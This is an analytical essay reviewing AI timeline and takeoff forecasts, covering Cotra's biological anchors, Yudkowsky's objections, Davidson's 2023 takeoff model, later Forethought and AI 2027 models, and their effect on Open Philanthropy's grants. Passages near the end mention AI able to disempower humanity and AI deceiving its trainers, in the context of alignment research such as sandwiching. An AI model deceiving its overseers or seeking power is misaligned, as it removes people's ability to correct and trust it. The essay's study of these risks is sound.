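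Cotra's model allows for better algorithms, which on most of the anchors halve the required computation every two to three years. Yudkowsky objected that this treats a new method as if it only reduced the computation needed by the old one. On his reading, the model implies that computation had become about 50 times more effective since 2006, so researchers with the techniques of 2006 and 50 times as much computation should be able to match any result of 2021. He didn't believe that they could, or that they could play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as the model would also imply.

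Cotra replied in the comments that her requirement for a given year is the computation a large team of good researchers would need if it had a few years to develop its methods and could buy unlimited computation. On that definition, she thought a team could have matched GPT a couple of years earlier with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more, though she wasn't sure of the ratios. Her answer makes a steady trend plausible over a few years, but gives little support for one over the 15 years in Yudkowsky's comparison.

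### Which of these arguments concerns continuity

The arguments from past forecasts and from the brain's use of computation are meant to show only that the anchors are uninformative, so they would hold even if progress were perfectly steady. If the compute required for AGI halved every two years, a forecaster who didn't know the starting level still couldn't give a date, and measuring brains wouldn't supply that level if machines work differently.

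The argument about new methods is incompatible with continuity, because it implies that the compute requirement can fall suddenly. If a new technique cuts the requirement a thousandfold in a year, effective compute jumps a thousandfold while chips and budgets stay on trend. AI's capabilities might not jump, though, because the new technique could start out only slightly better than the old one and pull ahead as developers scale it up.

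Yudkowsky also doubts that trends will continue after AI reaches human level. He recalls asking the inventor Ray Kurzweil, at a talk in about 2004, why computing would stay on the same curve for decades after machines matched people. His reasoning was that machines thinking thousands of times faster than people could do the research on chips. Kurzweil replied that this faster research was what would keep computing on the curve. Yudkowsky thought human researchers had produced the curve, and that it would change once machines did their work. Cotra's trends are open to the same objection because they leave out research by AI.

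Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, whether world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, appears once in Yudkowsky's dialogue. Humbali, a foolish character, thinks that anyone unsure of short timelines should move towards Open Philanthropy's picture of the future, in which output grows this way. Humbali confuses a late date for advanced AI with a gradual change. Cotra's calculation includes no such prediction about output, and Yudkowsky states that Open Philanthropy doesn't argue like Humbali.

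His answer to Humbali is only about dates. He points out that being unsure when AGI will arrive doesn't automatically mean expecting it later. A forecaster whose median is 50,000 years from now looks very uncertain, but would also have to be about 99% sure that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years.

### Evidence from chess

Readers of the essay made some of the best arguments on this point. Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and Yudkowsky's institute, wrote that the computation used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. Computation also drives much of the progress in software, because researchers need it for experiments. Shulman concluded that forecasters should give computation the most attention.

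Vanessa Kosoy asked whether old methods could match new ones given more computation, and in particular whether alpha-beta pruning, the classic way to search through moves in a game, could match AlphaGo with any sane advantage in computing power. Mark Xu replied that each algorithm has a range within which more computation helps and beyond which it helps very little, and that new algorithms mostly extend this range. If researchers find the next algorithm soon after they have enough computation to benefit from it, performance can keep rising smoothly across changes of method. This would reconcile steady progress with Yudkowsky's history of new paradigms. Kosoy found it suspicious that a single smooth relation should hold across very different algorithms.

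According to Christiano's figures from chess, a team with modern algorithms could have won the 1995 world computer chess championship using about one-fiftieth of the computation the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a factor of a thousand. But old programs basically can't reach modern strength with any amount of computation, so software looks much more important if the goal is to match the programs of 2015.

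In discussing takeoff, Christiano pointed out that a team that acquired 20 years of progress in chess software overnight would have gained at most a factor of 50 over its best rival. This is decent evidence against huge jumps from ordinary improvements. However, Christiano left out the newest chess engines, which use neural networks, to separate the computation spent on playing from that spent on development. The comparison therefore excludes the kind of change Yudkowsky was talking about.

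### Karnofsky's bounds

Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky on 23 December 2021 in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, arguing that Cotra had estimated when one very expensive route to transformative AI would become affordable. If somebody finds a cheaper route first, AI arrives earlier, so the possibility of new methods doesn't refute the estimate.

This defence works only if the expensive route could eventually succeed. Yudkowsky suspected that it couldn't, and that models built exactly like GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought something fairly similar to GPT would probably be enough, given vast amounts of computation and decades of further work. He also doubted that a new paradigm would dominate by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and he thought the field had probably changed methods more often before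 2012 because it was making less progress.

In reply to the 20-watt analogy, Karnofsky said he would be interested in a forecast based on energy if AI improved steadily as it used more energy productively, if it had roughly insect-like abilities at an insect's level of energy use, and if there were nothing better to measure. He thinks computation comes close to meeting these conditions. This is a good answer to the analogy because it relies on an observed relation between computation and performance, and doesn't require brains and chips to work alike.

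Yudkowsky had also cited Charles Platt's half-joking law that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. In 2020 Cotra reported a median of about 2050, which fits the law well. Matthew Barnett tested the law on a collection of past forecasts and found that a regression line through all of them fitted it poorly. The fit improved when he left out every forecast of a date after 2100, a choice he admitted was arbitrary. Karnofsky added that if transformative AI arrives around 2060, as he expected, or sooner, as Yudkowsky did, "a few decades" had long been a good forecast.

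Before this exchange, Karnofsky had listed the method's weaknesses himself in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. The method "acts as if" developers will build transformative AI through brute-force trial and error, which he thought they almost certainly wouldn't do, and as if computation were the only major obstacle, although finding suitable data and training environments might be harder. A breakthrough inspired by neuroscience could also bring transformative AI much sooner than the model implies. He contrasted the method with climate models, which are meant to include every major factor, whereas Cotra's leaves out some that are almost certain to matter.

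He used it to decide which probabilities were reasonable:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33–90% |

Karnofsky's forecast for 2060 shows how much judgment went into these probabilities. If Cotra's trends held, developers could afford enormous training runs by then, and they would have had 40 years to deal with the other obstacles. He would therefore be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived, and would normally put the probability that it had at 60–65%. He lowered this to 50% because he thought such a big claim carried a burden of proof.

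Karnofsky also described how he expected AI to develop. Narrow systems would prove useful, attract money and produce data for further training. They would spread through the economy and become less narrow, until some combination of them could automate enough research to transform the world, without any single decisive training run. Karnofsky didn't get this gradual picture from Cotra's model, and his bounds would be just as reasonable if the last step came suddenly.

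### Alexander's spaceship

Scott Alexander (2022) reviewed the whole dispute in *Biological Anchors*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander imagines a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when people will build ships that travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist uses its size as an anchor, putting its diameter at about 350 kilometres, which is ten times too low. The largest ship of 1858 is 200 metres long, so ships must grow 1,750-fold. If their length doubles every 18 years, they will reach that size in 2052, the year in which Cotra's model reaches a 50% chance of transformative AI. Alexander admits to choosing the numbers to produce this match. The trend in ship size might be perfectly smooth, but the scientist could not use it to predict space travel without knowing about rockets.

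Alexander raises the defence that computation is more relevant to AI than size is to spaceflight, since someone with enough computation could in principle rerun evolution until something intelligent appeared. Better methods would then be ways to do the same thing with less computation, which the model already has a term for. But he also has the Victorian make the same defence, by arguing that someone could stand a large enough ship on its end and climb it into space.

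Alexander found two of Yudkowsky's points persuasive: that biology may be a useless guide, and that paradigm shifts are more realistic than gradual improvement. But these points mostly make the forecast date more uncertain, and Yudkowsky also claimed that Cotra's date was too late. Alexander noted that earlier forecasters had erred by expecting AI too soon, and that a new paradigm could need more computation, as deep learning did. Yudkowsky answered that methods have been moving away from anything like evolution's blind search and towards the way a single brain learns, which takes far less computation.

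Two arguments kept Alexander from dismissing the report. Shulman argued that new methods tend to appear once the computation for them exists. Christiano compared natural and artificial versions of the same thing, such as plants and solar panels. Cotra drew on this comparison in assuming that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's computation. Nature usually does better than human designers, perhaps by a few orders of magnitude, and Alexander thought a forecaster could add this difference to the margin of error.

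The comparison gives no single factor that holds across fields, since Christiano's estimates spanned five orders of magnitude. The estimates also change over time. A few decades ago solar power was several orders of magnitude worse than nature's version, and in a few more decades it may be better. The size of the factor strongly affects the forecast date. In the simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, the computation a project can afford grows by about 36% a year once algorithms and budgets have reached their limits. If training needed 100 times as much computation as Cotra thought, training would become affordable about 15 years later.

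Alexander concluded that the report had changed his mind by more than "literally zero". Its median forecast was close to what he already believed from a forecasting site and a survey of experts. He also doubted that choosing between Cotra's dates and Yudkowsky's earlier ones would change much in practice, because funders seemed willing to pay for good safety research either way.

### The same framework with an earlier date

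Kokotajlo accepted Cotra's framework but rejected her numbers. In what is evidently his review, posted under *Draft report on AI timelines*, he calls the report the best thing anyone has written on AI timelines and compares the framework to a climate model, the comparison that Karnofsky rejected.

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) asks what developers could have built by 2020 if every computer had become a trillion times faster (12 orders of magnitude, or "OOMs") in 2016. The largest projects would have used about 10³⁵ FLOP instead of 10²³. He describes five possibilities. One is a version of AlphaStar the size of a human brain, trained to play 30,000 different games and to predict text and video. Another is a neuron-by-neuron simulation of a brain. Running it for a simulated year takes about 10²⁵ FLOP, so developers could try 100,000 variants in each of 100,000 generations.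 A third is to repeat evolution, which by Cotra's estimate takes 10⁴¹ FLOP, so the developers' version would have to be a million times as efficient as natural evolution.

Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that such a world would have had transformative AI by the end of 2020, down from 99% before he allowed for his own overconfidence. Cotra's distribution implies about 50%, because its median is roughly 10³⁵ FLOP. Kokotajlo estimated that raising this probability to 80%, while keeping the rest of Cotra's model, would move the median date from 2050 to around 2040. He offered the five projects as an aid to intuition, and they make a stronger case about what the systems would train on than about what they could then do.

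In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Kokotajlo explained that he replaces the six anchors with his own distribution for the computation required, informed partly by the anchors. Adam Shimi replied that this doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection, because nobody knows how much computation AGI requires. Kokotajlo thought people needed a probability distribution anyway, for example to advise someone on whether to go to graduate school, and that Cotra's framework was the best way he knew to get one.

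So the framework can give early dates as easily as late ones. Under the simplified version of Cotra's trends, with the same chip prices and budgets for both anchors, the median compute requirement becomes affordable in about 2028 for the lifetime anchor and 2044 for the medium-horizon anchor. Karnofsky knew several people whose readings of the report had led them to median timelines of 15 years or less.

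Kokotajlo also wanted to forecast the point of no return instead of transformative AI. He expected the two to come within a few years of each other, so the change would hardly affect the date. But it would remove economic growth from the definition of what is being forecast, so a forecaster could use the framework without a view on whether growth will speed up gradually.

### Is it just Moore's law?

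The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model mostly restates Moore's law, in the loose sense of a long exponential fall in the price of computing. For the medium-horizon anchor, the median compute requirement was about 11.5 orders of magnitude more than the $1 million budget of 2020 could buy. In the simplified calculation, larger budgets close 5.6 of these by 2044, better algorithms close 3, and cheaper chips close 2.9. Moore's law therefore closes about a quarter of the gap, and the growth in spending closes about half. The estimates from biology also matter, since the same price trend gives dates about 25 years apart for the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors.

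The charge is fairer for later dates, when budgets and algorithms are near their limits and cheaper chips have to close most of any remaining gap. It is also fair in a broader sense, because the model arrives at its date entirely by extending exponential trends from 2020.

Alexander assumed slower progress in chips, lower economic growth and a much lower cap on spending, which make the median later. He also assumed faster improvement in algorithms and gave more weight to the lifetime anchor, which make it earlier. Together these changes moved the median only to about 2065. Hadshar's median of about 2090, from the superforecasters' inputs, is a better guide to how much the trends matter.

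### What the dispute settled about continuity

The dispute settled very little about continuity. Kokotajlo's and Cotra's forecasts differed by a decade or more even though both used the same smooth trends, and Karnofsky defended the method without relying on the gradual path he expected.

Yudkowsky gave good reasons to doubt that the computation required for AGI falls at a steady rate over decades, but he had no measurements of how much past changes in method had reduced computing requirements. Christiano's chess figures left out the most relevant change. In Xu's account, new methods arrive at about the time that enough computation for them becomes available. That would make progress steady overall, but the evidence for it came from only a few fields.

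The disagreement about GPT was the easiest part to test. If models like GPT stopped improving soon after GPT-3, further progress would require a new method and might come in a jump. If they kept improving as developers made them larger, Cotra's trends would be a reasonable guide for at least the next few years, though a jump could still come later.

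## The 2023 takeoff model, which let AI speed up AI research

By August 2022, Ajeya Cotra had moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, a change that Zach Stein-Perlman (2022) drew attention to on 3 August in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. Cotra now gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15%) and 60% by 2050. Models like GPT had kept improving after GPT-3, which made her slightly more confident in her framework, but she had bigger reasons for the change. The most important was that AI might speed up AI research before it could do most other work. Davidson built a full model of this feedback.

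### A lower bar for transformative AI

In 2020 Cotra pictured a transformative model as one that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of machine-learning researchers and engineers would be enough, because the resulting systems would quickly produce better ones, which could then automate the rest of science. If human researchers would need ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist, AI developers that made the field ten times as fast would shorten that to about one year.

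This also changed her view of horizon length. She had expected a transformative model to need long horizons because it would have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person does. A model that mostly writes code may not need to, because there is plenty of code to learn from. She therefore gave significant weight to a new anchor, the computation needed to scale a language model to roughly the size of a brain. Its horizon is about one subjective second, compared with an average of about 32 seconds for her old short-horizon anchor.

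Other corrections moved her forecast in the same direction. A dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed, and AI had beaten forecasters' expectations on some benchmarks. She also thought her steady trends for chips and algorithms were too simple, because profitable AI would attract more research money and AI might do some of the research. She credited Carl Shulman with raising this point and Davidson with working it out.

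Cotra still did not expect a jump, and she doubted that developers would stumble on a "deep core of intelligence" that suddenly made AI far more general. One reader asked whether the ability to automate AI development was such a core. Cotra replied that coding models already did a little of a researcher's work and would take over more of it, perhaps quickly, but not after a long period in which little happened.

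Another reader doubted that researchers' labour was the main constraint. The record scores on two benchmarks that had impressed forecasters came from fairly simple methods and huge amounts of computation, and removing people from the process wouldn't have made the computers faster. Cotra's tenfold example doesn't address this objection. A model of the feedback needs to represent the work that AI can't speed up.

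### From a fifth of the work to all of it

Davidson's report came out in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT, though he had probably worked out most of the argument earlier. In the summary Open Philanthropy published, he defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from handing the task to AI and could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. There must also be enough computation to run AI in place of everyone who does the task.

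Davidson's definition of cognitive tasks includes the thinking involved in manual jobs, such as a plumber working out what is wrong and deciding what to do next, but not the physical labour.

He admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year and workers receive about half of it, so AI that could do a fifth of their work could add about $10 trillion a year.

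This measures what AI could do, and actual use may lag far behind. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that if AI is safe, people will take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of economic tasks to using it for more than 95%.

### Four orders of magnitude

Like Cotra, Davidson assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. His median estimate is 10³⁶ FLOP. His best guess is that training AI that can do only 20% of tasks takes 10,000 times less effective compute, or 10³² FLOP, though he considers a gap of anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

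The evidence for this gap is indirect. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which implies a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Trends on language benchmarks suggest that AI will need about 10,000 times as much computation to master some of them as others. The gap could be wider if developers can automate the easiest jobs with short-horizon training but need horizons of months for the hardest.

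Comparisons with brains suggest a narrower gap. In people, a brain 10% larger goes with about five extra IQ points. "Extrapolating heroically", Davidson calculates that a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points, surely enough to cover the range. A model ten times larger might need 100 times the training computation, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude.

Automating only part of a job is also hard, because one person usually does many connected tasks and knows the context of them all. AI that could take over a fifth of such a job without a reorganisation might be close to being able to do the whole job.

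### Once around the loop

Davidson first estimates how fast developers would close the gap without help from AI. He assumes that investors "wake up" once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. From then on, world spending on AI chips doubles every three years, and the share of those chips used in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a limit.

Research spending rises too. Davidson estimates from past data that each time cumulative spending on hardware research doubles, the computation a dollar buys doubles about five times. For software, efficiency doubles about 1.25 times with each doubling of cumulative spending. Altogether, the largest training run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by about 0.4 once its share of chips stops rising, so growing by four orders of magnitude takes about eight years.

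He then lets AI do some of the research. Take software alone, at the moment when the largest run reaches 10³² effective FLOP:

1. AI can now automate 20% of tasks in the economy. Davidson guesses that it can automate between 20% and 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, which may be easier to automate than the average job.
2. Researchers move to the tasks that remain, and AI does its own share in large quantities. Research goes about 1.3 times as fast at the lower figure and 1.8 times as fast at the higher one.
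3. Investment alone would have doubled software efficiency every 2.2 years. With AI's help, it doubles every 1.2 to 1.7 years.
4. The next large run therefore uses more effective compute than it otherwise would have, and AI can do more of the research. Once it can do half, research goes at least twice as fast as it would without AI.

Similar feedback loops exist in chip design and in the wider economy, where higher output pays for larger training runs. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, which works against all of these loops.

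Davidson's answer to the problem of tasks that AI can't do comes from economic models of automation. If AI automates a fraction *x* of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least

1/(1 − *x*)

With unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, output rises further, but the human tasks hold it back. At Davidson's best guess for the strength of this bottleneck, the most it can reach is

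1/(1 − *x*)³

Automating half the tasks therefore raises output twofold to eightfold, and automating three-quarters raises it fourfold to 64-fold. He also adds a bottleneck from machinery, which in software research is a limit on the computation available for experiments. The strength of these bottlenecks is mostly guesswork, and a reader who thinks research is limited more by computation than by people can make them stronger.

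A footnote contains a simpler version of the whole calculation. Let *u* be the share of the journey to full automation that remains. Without feedback, developers move at a constant speed of 1, and crossing the last 80% takes 0.8 units of time. With feedback, their speed is 1/*u*, because people can concentrate on the tasks that are left. The crossing then takes

∫ *u* d*u* from 0 to 0.8 = 0.32

units of time, so feedback makes takeoff 2.5 times as fast. The speed rises without a break the whole way, and most of the time goes on the early part of the journey.

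Davidson's simulations give similar ratios overall. The full *Takeoff speeds report* compares takeoff with and without AI's help in several scenarios:

| Scenario | Years with AI's help | Years without |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, best guesses | 3.7 | 16.5 |
| Medium timelines, best guesses | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| Long timelines, best guesses | 15.7 | 63.6 |
| Medium timelines, inputs that favour fast takeoff | 0.4 | 0.9 |
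| Medium timelines, inputs that favour slow takeoff | 27.0 | 46.5 |

In the fastest scenario, takeoff lasts less than a year even if AI does not speed up AI research, because the gap is narrow and the share of the world's chips used for training rises quickly. Although research feedback is a major cause of fast takeoff in Davidson's model, fast takeoff can therefore happen without it.

### Three years, give or take a lot

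The medium scenario uses a single best guess for each input and gives a takeoff of five years. Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he considered plausible. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. The median is shorter than five years partly because he excluded combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which reduced the typical gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. He also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work. The median is 4.3 years if takeoff is counted from when AI can do 20% of AI research rather than 20% of all work.

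After adjusting for things the model leaves out, his own probabilities are about 25% for a takeoff of less than one year, 50% for less than three and 80% for less than ten. These include some chance of a discontinuity. Assuming there is none, he still gives about 15% to less than one year and 60% to less than five.

The median date for AGI is also earlier than in Cotra's model, 2043 instead of 2053, although the distribution of training requirements is nearly the same. Davidson attributes about six years of the change to help from earlier AI systems and about two to faster growth in spending. He kept Cotra's cautious assumption that software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later identified the assumption of slow algorithmic progress as the forecasts' largest error.

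If the difficulty of AGI stays the same, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner, because a wide gap between useful AI and AGI means that useful AI appears early and has longer to help with research. But if AGI is easier to build than Davidson thinks, it arrives sooner and takeoff is faster. When he lowered the median requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median date moved to 2034 and the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years.

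### Steep without a break

Davidson agrees with Christiano that takeoff will probably be continuous, but he doesn't think continuity makes it slow. AI progress is fast in his model because spending rises, chips and software improve, and AI does more of the work, all at the same time. The model includes no discovery of a missing ingredient and no company that leaps ahead of the trend.

A smooth model doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff on Christiano's doublings test, and Davidson's figures for world output fall close to the line between slow and fast. Ten years before full automation, the median doubling time in his simulations is 21 years. It falls to 8.4 years with five years to go, 2.4 years with two to go and 0.7 years with one to go. Interpolating between these figures gives growth of roughly 80% in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, just short of the doubling required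 for a slow takeoff. The interpolation is crude, since the medians come from different simulations, and Davidson thinks the growth rates are too high because he left out delays in using AI.

He expects the sharpest acceleration before AGI, and gives a simple argument for this. Suppose AGI systems improve their own algorithms until their total output doubles. They could then do the same amount of work again in half the time. But further improvements are usually harder to find, so the second doubling takes more than half as long as the first. The same applies to later doublings, so AI speeds up gradually even as it becomes enormously productive. A sudden change has to come from the transition to AGI, or from developers rapidly redirecting some input, such as computation, to AI research afterwards. He still thinks superintelligence would probably follow AGI within a year.

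Like Yudkowsky, Davidson thinks regulation might keep AI out of most of the economy until very late, so AI's effects could be abrupt even if its abilities grew smoothly. He gives about a 15% chance that AI capable of disempowering humanity will exist before AI adds $3 trillion a year to the world economy.

### What remains assumed

Davidson derives the rates at which chips and algorithms improve from research spending and AI's help, whereas Cotra assumed constant rates. The acceleration is therefore a result of his model. It is smooth because he assumes that better algorithms only reduce the computation required, and that AI's share of tasks rises smoothly with effective compute. No setting of his inputs produces an AI that can do 20% of tasks one month and 90% the next with the same effective compute.

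The gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do 100% determines the whole curve relating effective compute to the share of tasks AI can do. Each tenfold increase in effective compute lets AI do more new tasks than the previous one did, and the gap between 1% of tasks (approximately) and 20% is always half the gap between 20% and 100%, measured in orders of magnitude. Davidson chose this shape partly for convenience, and suspected that the first gap was really at least as large as the second.

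Under this choice, evidence that the hardest tasks need more compute than expected oddly lowers the estimated requirement for the easiest ones. Suppose a forecaster leaves the requirement for 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP but raises the requirement for AGI from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹. The gap widens from four orders of magnitude to seven, so the requirement for the first 1% of tasks falls from 10³⁰ to about 3 × 10²⁸. This brings forward the date when investment in AI speeds up.

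Davidson assigned a probability of about 6% to a substantial jump near human level, meaning more than ten years of earlier progress arriving at once. He also tried to defend the argument from chimpanzees to humans against Christiano's reply that evolution wasn't selecting for technology. He imagined that evolution had been selecting for speed all along, producing cheetahs and falcons, and had then happened to produce a slow animal that invented cars and rockets. Those inventions would outpace every animal that evolution had selected for speed. He considered this only slight evidence that a new AI technique could bring a sudden leap, since nobody has observed such a history and AI research doesn't work much like evolution.

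### Reviewers' objections

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an expert reviewer pressed this point harder, comparing the project to a valuable attempt in 1750 to predict the industrial revolution without knowing about electricity or aircraft. The reviewer would not have been shocked if some new trick had taken AI "over the finish line" within a few years. The reviewer's example of such a trick was chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering. This seemed to be a new kind of ability, which a measure of how efficiently algorithms use computation can't capture.

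The reviewer also had data suggesting that the benefit of a change of method grows with scale, rather than multiplying effective compute by a constant. Transformers, the networks behind GPT, overtake an older design at about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and their advantage then widens as training runs grow. Going from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP would increase it by another factor of about 150. Three more such changes could make algorithms several million times better than Davidson's approach implies. This would be a problem for his dates even if no new method caused a sudden jump when it was introduced, since the benefit builds up gradually as training runs grow.

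The reviewer thought Davidson had combined his evidence about the gap wrongly. The gap is the difference between the easiest valuable task for AI and the hardest, so comparing dull and clever people, or weak and strong Go players, can at best give a minimum. Someone with several minimums should take the largest, not the average. That would make the gap wider than four orders of magnitude and takeoff slower. The reviewer expected a faster takeoff than Davidson did if a new trick made the model irrelevant, and possibly a slower one if the model was right.

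Davidson partly allowed for delays in putting AI to work by using a narrower gap. The reviewer doubted that a narrower gap was equivalent to a delay. Progress can accelerate without limit only if the delay between inventing something and using it shrinks towards zero, and Davidson needed to argue for that directly. The reviewer also suggested starting the model in 2012 and checking how well it predicted the next ten years.

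Trent Kannegieter offered five arguments for later dates than Davidson's, including the chip supply's dependence on Taiwan and problems with measuring economic growth. The discussion of *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* also covered the penalty for working in parallel, which means that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress. This penalty is one of the inputs that most affect Davidson's results, and it matters more when the researchers are AI systems, because companies could add millions of them at once.

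### The models that followed

One reader of *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* called Davidson's model "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff". Later models have mostly expanded one part of it and left out the rest.

Epoch AI's GATE keeps the economic side of the takeoff model. In *Comments from Ryan*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought GATE did better than earlier models at showing how companies earn money from automation and spend it on more chip factories. Davidson had simply assumed a growth rate for investment after the wake-up.

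Forethought, a research organisation that Davidson later joined, concentrated on software, starting from an appendix to the 2023 report. The appendix covers the case where AI has automated all AI research but has a fixed stock of chips. The outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *r* is above 1, better software adds to AI's research output faster than research gets harder, so each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. In image recognition, efficiency had grown by about 55% a year while the number of researchers grew by 19%, so *r* was about 2.9. Davidson expected *r* to be lower by the time of AGI, and a shortage of computation for experiments could also slow progress. He gave a 65% chance that each doubling would still come faster than the last, probably until software was a few hundred times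 better.

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Davidson returned to this question for Forethought in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* A follow-up by Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how large the acceleration would be. They gave about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. This work keeps the software loop and diminishing returns but leaves out chip research, the wider economy and the years in which AI can do only part of the research, so it reveals little about how abruptly full automation of research arrives.

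The takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, also leaves out the wider economy. It starts with an AI that codes better than the best human engineers and ends with superintelligence. The forecasters estimated how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, then divided by how much AI would be speeding up research at that stage. They put the speed-up at fivefold for the superhuman coder and 25-fold for an AI that outdoes the best human researchers. A step that would take people ten years takes two years at the first speed and less than five months at the second. In the forecast, getting from the superhuman coder to superintelligence takes about a year. The forecasters keep the feedback from AI to AI research but replace most of Davidson's economics with direct judgments about each step.

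The AI Futures Model, which the same group released in December 2025, is again built on equations. It keeps effective compute and a smooth feedback loop, and treats coding, computation for experiments, and the judgment to choose good experiments as separate inputs to research. The group estimates when coding will be automated by extending the trend in how long a software task AI can complete, instead of estimating AI's share of all economic work. The model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy.

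In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding is 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's is in the early 2030s, with a takeoff of about two years. These takeoffs aren't directly comparable with Davidson's three years, because he measures from when AI can do a fifth of all cognitive work to AGI, while they measure from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. Someone could accept Davidson's estimate along with either of theirs and expect the whole period, from a fifth of cognitive work to superintelligence, to take four or five years, or less if the two takeoffs overlap.

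## What the reports did to grants and research priorities

Open Philanthropy started this research to help decide where its money should go. A report could affect that only if it changed grantmakers' minds and they then funded different work. Its continuity assumptions could matter only if grantmakers also cared how gradually AI would improve, not just when it would arrive. Most of the evidence on whether this happened is indirect, because Open Philanthropy published its grants, often with a short explanation, but few of the discussions behind them.

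### A priority older than the reports

Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016, four years before Cotra's draft. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published that May, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a very thorough investigation would support that estimate, and highly confident that it would support a chance of at least 1%. Without this belief, he wrote, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but not such a high priority.

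Karnofsky formed this belief without a model, relying most on long discussions with three AI researchers who were friends of his, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, about which technical problems remained. A 2014 survey had asked AI researchers when there would be a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but Karnofsky thought most of the respondents had answered off the cuff. He also found little to go on in trends in computing power, which Cotra later put at the centre of her forecast.

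In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky argued that a funder should treat something that might happen within 20 years as urgent, because philanthropy is good at helping organisations and research fields grow, which takes many years. The timeline also affected what he thought worth funding. He had once believed that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that technical safety research done at the time would probably be irrelevant. He worried less about this once he thought transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, though he had also come to think that some of the research was worth doing whatever the timeline.

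Karnofsky's only point about speed was that rapid and unexpected progress could make the risks worse by leaving society less time to prepare. He thought such progress might happen if a few conceptual breakthroughs turned out to have very general uses. An expectation of gradual change influenced his priorities in one case, job losses from automation. He gave these less attention than accidents and misuse, partly because he expected opportunities to respond as they developed.

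The later reports left Karnofsky's estimate roughly where it was. Cotra's 2020 estimate of the chance by 2036 was about 15%, Davidson's outside view gave 8%, and Karnofsky's own figure in 2021 was still at least 10%. By his own account, AI would have deserved a lower priority if the chance had turned out to be negligible, but the reports gave him better arguments for roughly the belief he had started with. Cotra's 2022 update was a bigger change, raising her figure to 35%. But ChatGPT came out four months later, so it is hard to attribute anything Open Philanthropy did in 2023 to her forecast alone.

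### Practising on today's models

Continuity mattered more for the choice of research. In March 2021 Cotra argued for work she called "aligning narrowly superhuman models". GPT-3's training data included a vast amount of text about illness, and she thought the model could probably give better medical advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But it had been trained only to continue a text as a random internet user might. She wanted researchers to find ways to get the best possible advice out of such a model, even if it held more medical knowledge than the people training it.

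One of her suggestions, "sandwiching", uses a model that is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another. For example, expert programmers train a model to write short programs. Researchers then look for a way to help people who can't program train one equally well, perhaps by splitting the problem into parts or using other models to explain the code. They compare the result with the experts' model to see whether the method worked.

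This practice is useful only if its lessons carry over to much more capable systems. Cotra saw no particular reason why a technique that had worked in several fields, and for people of different skill levels, would stop working once models went from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better. She also thought it fairly likely that small cases of AI deceiving its trainers would come before any catastrophic ones, which would give researchers something to study. If AI jumped straight from harmless to far beyond human ability, researchers would have no small cases to study and no slightly superhuman models to practise on.

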